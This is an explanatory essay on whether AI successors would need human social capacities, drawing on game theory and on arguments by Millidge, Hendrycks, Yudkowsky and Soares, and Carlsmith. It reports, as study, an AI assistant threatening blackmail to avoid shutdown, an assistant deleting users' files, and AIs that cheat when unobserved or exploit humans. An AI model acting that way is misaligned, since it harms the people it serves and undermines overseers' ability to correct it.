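# Whether artificial successors to humans would need human social capacities

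## The question, and what humans do to keep cooperation going

Two agents can often do better by helping each other than by working alone, but each can often do better still by taking the other's help and giving none back. Hume illustrated this problem with two farmers in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*. One farmer's corn ripens today and the other's tomorrow, so both would gain if each helped with the other's harvest. But the second farmer feels no kindness for the first and expects no gratitude from him. If he helps today, the first farmer will have his harvest in and no reason to help tomorrow. So he doesn't help, the first farmer treats him the same way, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

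People can get past this standoff because they resent cheats, ask around about strangers, and care what others think of them. If artificial systems one day took over from humans, would they be in the farmers' position? If so, would they need anything like resentment, gossip or a sense of honour to get out of it?

In this report, a successor is an artificial system, or a population of them, that takes over humans' current role in running civilisation. A social problem, such as the farmers', is a difficulty that arises because agents with different goals or information depend on one another. A social capacity is an emotion, instinct, skill or other mental trait that an agent uses to deal with social problems. A cheat is an agent that takes the benefit of cooperation without doing its share.

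Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, uses "agent" for anything, natural or artificial, that perceives its surroundings, builds an internal picture of them and acts to pursue its goals. He reserves "cooperation" for agents that each have goals of their own. He excludes the computers that pass data along the internet because they have so little freedom to decide anything, even though each one keeps a table of the others it can reach and the network picks routes accordingly. A successor made of many machines would therefore have social problems only if the machines' goals or information could differ.

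### Three readings of "must"

The claim that any successor must have human social capacities can mean several things. The weakest version is that successors will also face situations where help is useful and cheating benefits the cheater. A stronger version is that successors in those situations will end up with something that keeps cheating in check. The strongest is that they will keep it in check the way humans do, with anger, gratitude and honour, or something very similar.

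Needing to cooperate does not guarantee that a group will find a way to do it. Hume's farmers need each other's help and still lose their harvests. Returning help to those who gave it is one of the most important forms of human cooperation, yet *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity* describes it as rare in most other social animals, including primates. Living in groups evidently does not reliably produce it.

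A solution can also lie outside individual minds. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together, because each sees that the project fails if he shirks, but that a thousand neighbours cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the work to the others. His remedy was government, which gives a few people an immediate interest in getting the meadow drained and lets them make everyone else contribute. Some outside arrangement might likewise keep cheating in check in a population of machines, even if the individual machines had no social capacities.

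A distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr helps show the difference between some solution and the human kind of solution. Marr separated what a system computes, and why that is the right thing to compute, from the representations and procedure it uses to do so. He treated the physical material that carries out the procedure as a third level. For example, a shopkeeper who adds on paper by carrying digits and a chip that switches binary circuits get the same sum by different procedures.

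In *AIs and Humans with Agency*, the mathematician Mumford (2026) takes from Marr's book *Vision* the idea that brains and AIs have to solve the same problems, so a single theory of the computation should cover both. He extends this to social life. Anyone who works in a team has to understand that colleagues have their own desires, plans and feelings. Children reach this understanding at around four or five and show it in cooperative play, while adult planning skills don't fully develop until adolescence. Mumford thinks an AI employee would need the same understanding and would have to read its colleagues' emotions. But he assumes it would have no emotions itself, so in Marr's terms it would perform the same computation as a human by a different procedure.

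So even a very good argument that successors will face human problems doesn't show that they will solve them by the same procedure as humans. The procedures could still turn out to be similar, and Mumford himself sees large parallels between the brain and today's language models (AI systems that learn from text), but that similarity needs a separate argument.

### What humans do

People notice cheats and punish them. Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the transcript of a talk on societies of AIs, explains anger as a way of doing this: someone sees another person violating the social contract, gets annoyed and retaliates. On this account, envy also helps, because it sets people against anyone who is becoming powerful enough to ignore everybody else. This is an evolutionary interpretation, separate from the experiments on whether people are especially good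 at spotting cheats. Anger may also compensate for shortsightedness. Hume thought that people routinely prefer a trivial advantage now to a much larger one later, and the benefits of keeping order mostly come later, but an angry person wants to act at once. A machine that weighed the future more evenly might not need anger to make it act.

People also share information and judge its source. Nobody can watch everyone, so most of what a person knows about possible partners comes from other people, who may be mistaken or lying. Kuipers defines trust as the intention to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations about another's intentions or behaviour, and he builds on an earlier model in which ability, benevolence and integrity make someone seem trustworthy. A listener can apply this model to a piece of news by asking whether the speaker is in a position to know, wishes the listener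 well, and generally tells the truth. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a used car priced at $8,000 that is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The purchase makes sense only if the buyer thinks the chance that the car works is above 80 percent. The salesman's word should not change that estimate if honest and dishonest salesmen would say the same thing.

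Finally, people guard their own reputation while tracking everyone else's. A reputation is what others believe about an agent's past conduct, which they use to decide how to treat that agent. A good reputation brings people help from those they have never helped, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. The usual explanation of why people keep promises, which *If Anyone Builds It* follows, is that known promise-keepers get more offers. But that reward comes much later, and natural selection has trouble producing a mind that keeps its word only when its reputation is at stake. An instinctive distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve. This would explain why people sometimes honour a deal with a partner who can do nothing more for them. People also find it hard to remember past dealings accurately, especially over long periods, as Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) note in *Comparing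 reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*.

### Why cheating wins a single round

The farmers' trouble has a simple mathematical form called the donation game. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, use its repeated version as the most basic model of returned favours. Each of two players decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to help. Helping costs the helper c and gives the other player b, where b is larger than c. Cheating costs nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, the first player's payoffs are these:

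| | Other player helps | Other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| First player helps | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| First player cheats | 3 | 0 |

If the other player helps, the first player gets 2 by helping and 3 by cheating. If the other player cheats, the first player gets −1 by helping and 0 by cheating. Cheating is better by 1 in both cases, and it has no effect on what the other player does. The second player can reason the same way, so both cheat and get 0, although they could have had 2 each if both had helped.

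This makes the donation game a special case of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. The familiar version with prisoners is also a donation game under the figures in *If Anyone Builds It*. Two silent prisoners serve two years each, and two informers serve three each. If only one informs, the informer serves one year and the other serves four. Informing always takes one year off the informer's sentence and adds two to the other prisoner's, so b = 2 and c = 1, counted in years of freedom. In other versions, the gain from defecting depends on what the other player does. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* uses payoffs of €3 each for mutual cooperation, €1 each for mutual defection, and €5 for the defector and nothing for the cooperator when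 only one defects. Defecting therefore gains €2 against a cooperator and €1 against a defector, so it is still the better choice in both cases.

The players do not have to be selfish for this to hold. The payoffs stand for whatever each player wants, and *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the story can be retold so that defecting against a cooperator is the most altruistic outcome in each player's eyes. Two machines that wanted to cure different diseases could be stuck in this game over a shared laboratory. The dilemma depends on how their goals relate. If the goals were completely opposed, one machine's gain would always be the other's loss, and they would have no reason to cooperate. If each counted the other's gains and losses fully as its own, helping would be worth 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the other did, and the dilemma would vanish.

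### Why meeting again changes the answer

Direct reciprocity means helping those who have helped you. Its best-known strategy is tit for tat: help in the first round, then do whatever the other player did in the previous round. *Game theory in biology* cites a brief mention of it in a 1965 book by Rapoport and Chammah. It became famous when it won a computer tournament of strategies that Robert Axelrod had invited experts to submit.

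Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, works out when tit for tat can hold its own against a player who always cheats. Let w be the probability that the same two players meet for another round. Two tit-for-tat players help each other every time. With b = 3 and c = 1, each gets 2 in the first round, another 2 with probability w, another 2 with probability w², and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − w). A player who always cheats takes 3 from a tit-for-tat partner in the first round and gets nothing after that. Always cheating is therefore the worse reply to tit for tat when

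2/(1 − w) > 3, which is the same as w > 1/3.

In general, mutual help is worth more than cheating when (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b. If w, the chance of meeting again, is one in five, mutual help is worth 2.5, which is less than cheating. Its value rises to 4 when the chance is one in two, and to 20 when it is nine in ten.

Against tit for tat, helping lowers a player's payoff by c now and raises it by b in the next round, if there is one, so helping is worthwhile when w times b is more than c. The same threshold applies to more cautious forms of cheating. A player who cheats once and then goes back to helping saves 1 now, but gets −1 instead of 2 in the next round while the partner retaliates. The expected loss is 3w, which outweighs the gain when w is above one third.

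The players must also not know which round will be the last. If they did, each would do better by cheating in that round, just as in a single game. They would then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they would cheat there too, and so on back to the first round.

Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it likely. With b = 3 and c = 1, a lone tit-for-tat player in a population of cheats gets −1 from each partner, while the cheats get 0 from one another, so universal cheating is stable too. If partners meet at random, Nowak's payoffs imply that tit for tat does better than constant cheating once its share of the population exceeds (1 − w)/(2w). That share is half when w is one half, and about 6 percent when w is nine tenths.

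The calculation also leaves out mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players cheats by accident, the pair falls into a long run of retaliation. A variant called generous tit for tat avoids this by sometimes helping a partner who has just cheated. With the numbers used here, it helps two times in three.

Tit for tat, the short rule that won Axelrod's tournament, served some of the functions of gratitude and resentment without either emotion. But the rule requires information about whether this is the same partner as before and what that partner did last time, and the tournament supplied both. Outside a tournament, agents have to find these things out, often from others who may be wrong or lying, and many human social capacities serve that purpose.

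Beren argues that competition among many artificial successors of roughly equal power would favour cooperation, along with defences against cheats that humans would recognise as similar to their own. *If Anyone Builds It* holds that sufficiently capable machines would get the practical benefits of something like honour, but probably by means that have little in common with the human emotion. A third view is that the problem of sustaining cooperation may disappear, either because a singleton (a single decision-making agency with no rival able to challenge it) takes over, or because machines merge or monitor one another so thoroughly that cheating becomes impossible.

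## The view that competing machines would develop similar social capacities

In December 2025, Beren Millidge gave a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego on what AIs would come to value if many of them competed. The explanation of anger and envy described earlier comes from that talk. He distinguishes "AI monotheism", in which one system improves itself until it has no rival, from "AI polytheism", in which perhaps trillions of systems compete in a lasting balance. His argument applies to polytheism. He grants that a system without rivals could have any values, since nobody could hold it in check.

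Many people worry that competition among AIs would eliminate anything like human values. Millidge takes this worry from "Meditations on Moloch", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. AIs can copy themselves very quickly, so their numbers could grow until resources barely supported them, which economists call a Malthusian state. AIs that spent resources on growth would then outcompete any that spent them on kindness.

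Millidge replies that life has been in this state for most of its history. A great many kinds of plankton live on the same sunlight in much the same water, without a single best kind displacing the rest. Energy an organism uses for one ability is not available for another, which favours specialists. Each new species also creates openings for others. And when one species becomes very common, the rest gain by specialising against it (frequency-dependent selection), which Millidge compares to a coalition forming against someone trying to take over. The plankton show that hard competition can sustain variety, but he concedes that they presumably have no values. His case for social capacities therefore rests on animals that cooperate, above all humans, who came out of the same kind of competition.

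### How competition could lead to anger and honour

Where individuals are fighting one another, a few who band together gain an advantage over the rest. But a group whose members help one another also offers easy pickings to a cheat. The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 can illustrate both effects. Suppose ten agents each play one round with each of the other nine:

| | Each helper gets | Each cheat gets | Group total |
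|---|---|---|---|
| All ten help | 18 | – | 180 |
| Nine help, one cheats | 15 | 27 | 162 |
| All ten cheat | – | 0 | 0 |

A group with one cheat still does far better than a group of cheats, but the cheat does better than anyone else in the group. If others copy whoever does best, cheating will spread until the group loses its advantage.

A group therefore needs a way to make cheating unprofitable if it is to last. In this example, cheating raises an agent's total from 18 to 27, so any penalty above 9 would be enough. On Millidge's account, anger gets people to impose the penalty, and envy helps stop anyone from becoming too strong to punish.

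He treats honour differently, grouping it with kindness, charity, duty, justice and piety as abstract values that societies build on top of the drives people share with other mammals. Nobody is born knowing these values, so each generation has to teach them to the next. Kuipers similarly describes ethics as an evolved body of cultural knowledge that encourages individuals to act for the good of their society.

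Machines could acquire drives and abstract values in different ways. Something like anger might have to arise through selection or training among the machines themselves, whereas honour could come directly from human writing. Millidge points out that language models already understand such values well because the text they learn from is full of them. But a machine that inherited its sense of honour from human writing wouldn't show that competition produces honour in successors that had never learned from such writing.

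Cooperation has evolved independently many times, and many animals show something like affection, play and anger. Millidge takes this as evidence of a more general tendency and infers that societies of AIs might converge on similar arrangements, and perhaps on similar values. The independent origins are good evidence that cooperation recurs, but the affection of dogs is weaker evidence that feelings recur, because dogs and humans inherited much of their brains from common ancestors.

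### Six conditions

Millidge gives six conditions under which he expects cooperative values to evolve, and several reasons why AIs might not meet them.

Cooperation depends on the AIs having roughly equal power, because a group can punish only a member it can overpower. The equality doesn't have to be exact, since an AI that could defeat any single rival might still lose to an alliance of them. Millidge expects most of the interesting politics to happen in this situation. An AI stronger than all its rivals combined would have little reason to cooperate.

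Cooperation requires positive-sum dealings, in which the parties can gain more in total than they lose. Humans want many different things at different times, which gives them plenty to trade. Millidge worries that AIs might have much narrower goals and pursue them indefinitely. If one AI cared only about paperclips and another only about staplers, they would both want the same metal, but both would gain by avoiding a war that destroyed it. Narrow goals would therefore reduce the opportunities for cooperation without eliminating them.

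Much of human morality exists to prevent cheating and deception. If cheating were impossible, agents could cooperate without anger or honour. Millidge thinks AIs might make cheating impossible by reading one another's thoughts directly, and that this might be a good thing.

**Memory and reputation.** Without memory, every meeting is in effect a single round, and even forgiving versions of tit for tat can't work. Millidge expects AIs to remember more reliably than people, who may forget that someone behaved badly 60 years ago. AIs that kept complete records and didn't expect to die would also have many more rounds ahead, which could make it worthwhile to exchange even help that benefits the receiver only slightly more than it burdens the giver.

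Kuipers, in *AI and Society*, calls the good results of repeated games fragile because they depend on implausible assumptions about what individual agents can remember and infer. This objection is weaker for machines with excellent memories than for people.

Agents need to communicate to strike deals, settle disputes and form alliances. Millidge expects AIs to pass internal states directly to one another, which he compares to telepathy. That should make cooperation easier. But he also suggests that AIs might merge instead of trading, which would make it unclear how many agents there were.

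Millidge thinks of rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as shortcuts for agents with limited computation. Stealing usually provokes retaliation, and someone who can't work out the exceptions does better by never stealing. An AI that could work out every case would not need the rule. It could cooperate as long as cooperation benefited it and cheat when it didn't. Millidge thinks such AIs might still have something recognisable as a civilisation, but they wouldn't have values in the moral philosopher's sense.

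Some of these conditions can conflict. Good memory and communication help agents cooperate, but the technology that provides them could also make lying impossible or erase the boundaries between agents. Human-like capacities seem to belong to a middle range, where agents remember and communicate well enough to cooperate but can't inspect or predict one another well enough to do without defences. Humans are in this range, but Millidge gives no strong reason to think a successor would stay in it.

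One consideration in his favour is that the hardest thing for an AI to predict may be an equally capable AI that is trying to predict it in return. If so, giving every AI more computing power would make each one better at calculating but would also make its rivals harder to predict. Simple rules might then remain useful at any level of intelligence.

### A presumption that human behaviour is useful

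John David Pressman, who writes about AI, thinks that most human behaviour is instrumentally convergent, meaning that it would help an agent achieve almost any goal. He therefore presumes that any particular human behaviour is useful to agents in general unless there is a good reason to think otherwise. Even the wish for children may be an example. The sex drive is clearly innate, but for most of history children also gave a tribe more workers and warriors. Pressman finds it plausible that people wanted children largely for that reason, and points out that birth rates have been falling for 200 years as children have become an economic burden.

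Pressman puts the chance that there will be several AIs at about 90 percent. He argues that the delay in sending messages between stars would eventually force even a single mind to split up, and that hardly anyone now seems to expect to run one big AI. He puts the chance that these AIs would care about one another at 99 percent, though he warns readers not to take his figures literally.

The 99 percent figure depends on Pressman's roundabout argument about play. If AIs enjoyed mastering new skills, as people do when they play video games, they would want to play together, and they would have to treat one another fairly enough to keep the others playing. Pressman does not rely on grief. An AI might regret losing a colleague's labour, but if every AI had a backup, the loss would amount to little more than the price of a new body. Someone who doubts that AIs would want to have fun therefore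 has little reason to accept the figure.

Pressman's 90 percent estimate also covers more than Millidge's competing AIs, because he counts separated parts of the same mind as "others". If those parts shared all their goals, they might misinform one another by accident, but they would have no reason to cheat. So he is not estimating the chance that a successor would face the problem of Hume's farmers.

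Another difficulty is that much human behaviour may be a by-product of something useful. Biologists call these by-products spandrels, after the unplanned spaces between arches. One reply to Pressman is that AIs will probably get similar useful behaviour from different mechanisms, which will not have the same by-products. For instance, anger at cheats is useful, but people also get angry at a car that won't start, even though a car can't cheat. A machine that kept a list of cheats and refused to help them would deter cheating without getting angry at cars.

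This loss may matter because people admire some of the by-products, perhaps including keeping a promise to a dying friend that nobody else knows about. Pressman's presumption is therefore more convincing about machines refusing to deal with known cheats than about their having the feelings and scruples that accompany this in humans.

### Machines that work among humans

A more immediate reason AIs may need social skills is that they work with people. *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (2023) quotes Subbarao Kambhampati's 2016 presidential address to the AAAI, an association of AI researchers. He argued that AI systems working with humans need the kinds of intelligence that help humans work with each other. They have to model people's mental states, recognise their desires and intentions, behave in ways people can understand, and earn their trust.

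Mumford thinks an AI employee would have to read its colleagues' emotions without having any of its own, and describes two AIs that lacked this understanding. OpenClaw, an AI assistant with access to all its user's devices, was usually helpful but sometimes deleted important files or answered emails in the wrong tone. The other AI ran an office vending machine in an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. When an employee jokingly requested a one-inch cube of solid tungsten, the AI assumed that many others would want one, ordered a supply, and ran out of money when the cubes didn't sell.

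Mumford also discusses a case in which Anthropic gave an AI office assistant access to planted emails revealing that the chief executive was having an affair. When he told the assistant that he was going to turn it off, it threatened to expose him. Mumford treats this as another failure of social understanding. But a blackmailer has to know what the victim is afraid of, and the assistant seems to have judged that correctly, though it had no scruples about using the knowledge. Reading people's motives is as useful to a cheat as to a cooperator, so the need to work with humans would give AIs a reason to acquire the skill but not necessarily any goodwill.

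Machines might develop goodwill because people can refuse to deal with those they don't trust. Kuipers (2018), in *How can we trust a robot?*, argued that society will accept robots only if they show they are trustworthy by human social norms. In *AI and Society* he compares trusting today's AIs to trusting a climbing rope, which only has to perform reliably. As AIs make subtler judgements, he expects people to assess them more the way they assess one another, by reputation and observed behaviour.

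Kuipers also suggests making trustworthiness part of an agent's preferences. His version of the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the euro version described earlier, so an agent never gains more than 2 by defecting. If a designer gives the agent an internal reward for cooperating and an internal penalty for defecting, and the two add up to more than 2, the agent will prefer to cooperate whatever its partner does. Kuipers admits that this works only if the designer gets the amounts right. The result would be something like a sense of honour, but it would come from human designers who wanted machines they could trust, and competition among the machines might never have produced it.

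These pressures exist only while humans matter to the machines as customers, colleagues or supervisors. A successor has by definition taken over running civilisation. If humans have also left the economy, an AI will not lose work for misreading a person's tone or being distrusted. AIs would still have to understand one another's goals, but that would require knowledge of AIs, not humans. Skills and scruples from the earlier period might survive for a while, since new systems may learn from old ones, but nothing would maintain them.

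### Selection for selfishness

Competition preserves traits that help their possessors last, whether or not those traits are human or kind. The economist Robin Hanson applies a similar test to civilisations. In an interview that Faggella introduces in *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson warns that humanity is losing the adaptive capacities that once made civilisations robust. Unless humanity changes course, Hanson thinks, the present world order will probably collapse and a more adaptive one will replace it. By that standard, a social capacity would have to be adaptive to survive, even if humans valued it.

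The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks also begins with selection, but he expects it to favour selfish AIs. Selection requires that individuals vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AIs meet all three conditions because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and imitate whatever succeeds. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own traits at the expense of others, even if the agent has no selfish intent.

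He imagines one company telling its AI never to break the law and another telling its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that looks safe, so he expects it to do better and other companies to copy it.

How much better the second AI does than the first depends on enforcement. Suppose that breaking a law brings in 10 and the fine is 50. On average, breaking the law pays if the chance of getting caught is below one in five. If the chance is higher, the second AI will obey the law too and have no advantage over the first. Hendrycks's argument therefore holds only if there are many profitable opportunities to cheat, while Millidge expects the groups that last to be those that have removed most of these opportunities.

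Hendrycks and Millidge agree about more than their conclusions suggest. Hendrycks thinks that AIs could well return one another's favours, and that they would tend to favour their own kind. He expects humans to be left out, because reciprocity makes sense for an AI only while humans have something to offer it, and he compares this to how rarely people cooperate with ravens. In what appears to be his own reply in the discussion below the transcript of his talk, Millidge suggests that competing agents may be strongly drawn towards cooperation, but concedes that this cooperation needn't include humans or match human ideas of goodness.

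Millidge and Hendrycks disagree about whether those harmed by an agent's selfishness can punish it. Millidge assumes they can, because agents of roughly equal power can join forces against a cheat and remember who cheated. Hendrycks assumes they often can't, because he expects AIs to become far more capable than the humans they deal with, and companies and armies to relax their own controls to keep up with rivals. He also sees some promise in alliances of cooperators against cheats, but only as one of several imperfect safeguards that people would have to put in place.

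Both could be right about different relationships. If AIs stayed roughly equal to one another while humans fell far behind, the AIs might keep their promises among themselves but exploit people.

Hendrycks also suggests that if AIs could rewrite their own values, those that came to value only their own spread might outcompete all the others. This would undermine Millidge's view even among equals. Such AIs could still return favours and punish cheats, since doing so would often help them spread, but they would stop once it didn't.

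## The view that unlike minds would do the same work differently

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agree that almost any capable AI would have reasons to investigate unfamiliar things and to keep some of its agreements, but they don't think it would need human feelings to do either. They argue this most fully for curiosity in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and then extend the argument to honour and friendship.

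### Curiosity without the feeling

People investigate strange things partly out of curiosity, which involves much more than an urge to look. They enjoy finding things out, approve of that enjoyment, and may even feel fond of a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container in the trash. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an intelligent AI could investigate without this feeling. An AI that never looked into new things would miss facts it turned out to need, but it could look into them because it had worked out that doing so is useful.

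Such a mind would calculate the value of information, meaning how much better an agent can expect to do if it learns something before it acts. The used car described earlier is a simple example. It costs $8,000 and is worth $10,000 if it works. If the chance that it works is 70 percent, buying it loses $1,000 on average, so the buyer should not buy it. If a mechanic could tell for certain whether it works, the buyer would gain $2,000 seven times in ten and nothing otherwise, or $1,400 on average, so the inspection would be worth up to $1,400. If the chance were 90 percent, the inspection would be worth only $800, because buying without one would already gain $1,000 on average. A buyer could do this arithmetic without being interested in cars or feeling suspicious of salesmen.

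The calculation is harder when nobody knows in advance what the information might be good for. Someone might dig up an odd patch of ground out of curiosity and find treasure. But human curiosity is selective too. People are very curious about a squawking noise in the bathroom, less so about a discoloured patch of ground, and not at all about why their hand is still attached to their wrist. Evolution shaped these reactions by trial and error, and Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could set its own deliberately. It could study past discoveries that unexpectedly proved useful, then decide to investigate all squawking but dig up odd patches only when digging takes little effort. It could also revise this policy much faster than evolution can. Human curiosity has not adapted to modern science. People were long satisfied with the anger of Thor as an explanation for lightning, while the far more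 useful mathematical explanation often bores students.

Boredom leads people to try new things, but an agent could also do this without feeling bored. In a textbook problem, an agent has a limited number of pulls on a set of levers that pay different, unknown amounts. It does best by trying several and then sticking with a good one. An agent choosing trading partners has a similar problem, and it could try new partners from time to time without tiring of the old ones.

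Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI might understand how much people enjoy curiosity and still choose not to become curious. They imagine an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes. It can foresee that a version of itself built to seek happiness would be glad of the change, but would make fewer cubes, so it declines. They compare the offer to a drug that makes people love opening car doors. People already open car doors when they need to go shopping, and enjoying it wouldn't make them better at buying groceries.

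An AI that already valued discovery for its own sake could also foresee that a version without that value would pass up some discoveries, and it might refuse to change for the same reason as the cube-maker. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation, but this seems likely only if the AI regards the drive as a means to something else. Whether an AI keeps such a drive therefore depends largely on what it comes to care about before it can rewrite itself. Early in training, when an AI can't yet plan well enough to work out what exploring is worth, a built-in drive may be the easiest way to get it to explore.

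Yudkowsky and Soares say that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. They think pure calculation is the most likely outcome for a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). They are more confident that an AI would not specifically value the human form of curiosity.

### Honour as a shortcut

A person who kept promises only when their reputation was at stake would have to judge who was watching, who would hear about it, and how much those people would matter years later. People instead evolved a general distaste for cheating, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as a shortcut in *If Anyone Builds It*. The shortcut sometimes misfires badly, as when people have chosen death over dishonour, which doesn't help them have more descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares think these cases show what evolution could easily encode in a tribal species,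 not what all intelligent minds need.

AI developers use a different optimiser, gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to improve its performance. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would happen to find the same shortcut. If it did produce some preference about promises, they expect that preference to have strange results once the AI became powerful. They compare this to ice cream, which does little for reproduction but satisfies tastes that evolved because they helped people survive and reproduce. An AI that liked kept promises might, for instance, make billions of trivial promises to itself and keep them all.

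Proponents of this view add that human honour has never been fully reliable. Every or nearly every known culture has the idea of a promise, but not every culture expects people to keep deals with strangers. European powers broke some of their treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. In repeated-game terms, the Europeans believed they were in the last round. This is good evidence that honour may not protect the weak from the strong, even among humans, but weaker evidence about machines of similar power, which would still face later rounds.

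In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions how alien AIs' motives would be. Natural selection could not give people a direct desire for reproductive success, because until recently nobody had the concept. Today's AIs, by contrast, are first trained on a vast amount of human writing, so they have to understand ideas such as honesty early in training. Carlsmith thinks this makes such ideas more likely to shape what AIs want, though he grants that an AI could understand honesty without caring about it.

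If Carlsmith is right, gradient descent would not have to produce honour by chance, because people have already described it at length in the training text. But this would not help with a successor that had never learned from human writing. Carlsmith also finds it plausible that the motives of current AIs would look very strange if people understood them properly.

### Helping a partner who can't return the favour

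A comment below the *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* explains why it matters how an agent comes to cooperate. The comment is apparently by Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera who works on AI safety and the algorithms of the brain. It distinguishes agents that care about something like friendship for its own sake from agents that act like friends to get something else. It also distinguishes agents that follow a rule they worked out earlier from agents that work out what to do each time. A loyal friend and a creature of habit both help without stopping to calculate, but they may act differently when circumstances change.

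Suppose three machines each play the donation game with a different partner that plays tit for tat. Helping lowers the helper's score by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, and each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Helping therefore loses a machine 1 point now but brings it an expected 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points in the next round, so all three machines help. The first, the calculator, works this out every round. The second, the habit-follower, worked it out long ago and checks only every fifth round that its rule of helping still benefits it. The third, the friend, counts half of whatever its partner gains as a gain of its own.

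Then an accident leaves all three partners permanently unable to help anyone, but they can still benefit from help. Nobody else is watching, so the machines' reputations are not at stake.

| | Before the accident | Just after it | After the next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Helps | Stops | Does not help |
| Habit-follower | Helps | Helps | Stops |
| Friend | Helps | Helps | Helps |

The calculator stops at once because helping now would lose it 1 and bring nothing back. The habit-follower loses 1 each round until its next check. The friend gives up 1 so that its partner gains 3, but it counts half of that gain as its own, so by its own reckoning it comes out 0.5 ahead. It would stop helping if it counted less than a third of the partner's gain. In general, a friend keeps helping without any return if the weight it puts on its partner's gain is more than c/b, where c is what the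 helper gives up and b is what the partner gains. Tit for tat sustains cooperation only if the chance of meeting again passes the same threshold.

The comment argues that useful habits are fragile. As a child, its author habitually asked his parents to drive him places, and he dropped the habit almost immediately when it stopped being useful. He later used one kind of appointment calendar for five years and switched when someone suggested a better one. Even people of very limited intelligence revise such habits all the time. He therefore expects an agent that cooperates out of habit to betray its allies only a little later than one that recalculates each time.

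Before the accident, the three machines behave identically and would earn identical reputations, so it is hard to settle the matter by looking at how AIs behave now. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes a culture clash between people who expect powerful future AIs to pursue their goals ruthlessly and people who point out that neither humans nor language models have to behave that way. The good behaviour of language models shows that training can produce cooperative machines. But if an AI has never had much to gain by cheating, its record can't show whether it resembles the friend or the calculator.

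### When a fixed rule is worth keeping

Millidge's point about limited computation gives a reason for agents to follow stored rules. Suppose cheating would benefit an agent on one occasion in a hundred, by 1 unit each time. Identifying those occasions is then worth an average of 0.01 units per decision. If the calculation uses resources worth 0.02 units, the agent does better by never cheating and never thinking about it. If computing becomes ten times more efficient, the calculation uses only 0.002 units and is worth doing.

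The stakes also matter. If the rare opportunity would bring in 1,000, being able to spot it is worth 10 per decision, enough to justify even demanding calculation. An agent that could quickly recognise high stakes might do the full calculation only in those cases and otherwise follow the rule. Limited computation would then make it honest in everyday dealings but would not make it trustworthy in high-stakes situations, such as when it had a chance to seize power.

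Even with more computing, an agent might not be able to work out what to do when the outcome depends on equally capable rivals, so it might still follow some rules when the stakes are high. But an agent can follow a rule to save computation without feeling anything about the rule. Limited computation therefore supports Millidge's claim that AIs would have something like moral rules more than it supports his suggestion that they might have similar values.

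### Why a calculator might want a conscience

The economist Robert Frank gave a better argument for emotion in *Passions within Reason* (1988). He argued that emotions help people make commitments that others can believe. If someone acts only on calculated self-interest, others expect them to cheat whenever they would gain from it, so they miss opportunities that go to people with a conscience.

Hume's farmers illustrate this. Suppose that helping with a harvest leaves the helper 1 worse off and the other farmer 3 better off, and that the two will never meet again after tomorrow. If the first farmer, whose harvest is today, is purely calculating, neither helps, as in Hume's story, and both get 0. Now suppose that breaking his promise to help tomorrow would make him feel guilty, and that the guilt would be as bad for him as losing 2. He will then prefer to help tomorrow, because helping leaves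 him only 1 worse off. If the second farmer knows this, he will help today, and each will end up with 3 − 1 = 2. Being prone to guilt leaves the first farmer 2 better off, even though he never feels it.

This works only if the second farmer can tell what the first is like. If he can't, he loses 1 by helping today and gets 3 back only if the first farmer is honest, so helping is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above one third. A farmer who could convincingly fake a conscience would do best, since he would take the 3 and give nothing back. Frank's theory therefore depends on outward signs of emotion that are hard to fake, such as blushing.

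But the arithmetic would be the same if the loss of 2 were not a feeling. The first farmer could leave a deposit worth 2 with a neighbour and forfeit it if he failed to turn up. A machine could run a program that left it no way to back out, and another machine might be able to read the program and confirm this. A partner can rely on the promise if the agent would lose more than it gained by breaking it, the agent can't cancel the arrangement later, and the partner knows both of these things.

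Guilt has some advantages over a deposit. A deposit requires a trustworthy neighbour who can judge whether the farmer did a proper day's work, but a farmer can feel guilty about laziness that nobody else noticed. Guilt can also apply to situations that the farmers never thought to discuss. Machines with vague or hard-to-check duties to one another might need similarly broad commitments, though these would not have to be emotions.

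Frank's argument is a stronger objection to the idea of a machine that reconsiders everything at every step. Such a machine would often gain by changing itself into one that didn't. It would then keep its promises even if breaking them had become profitable, and to others this would look much like honour.

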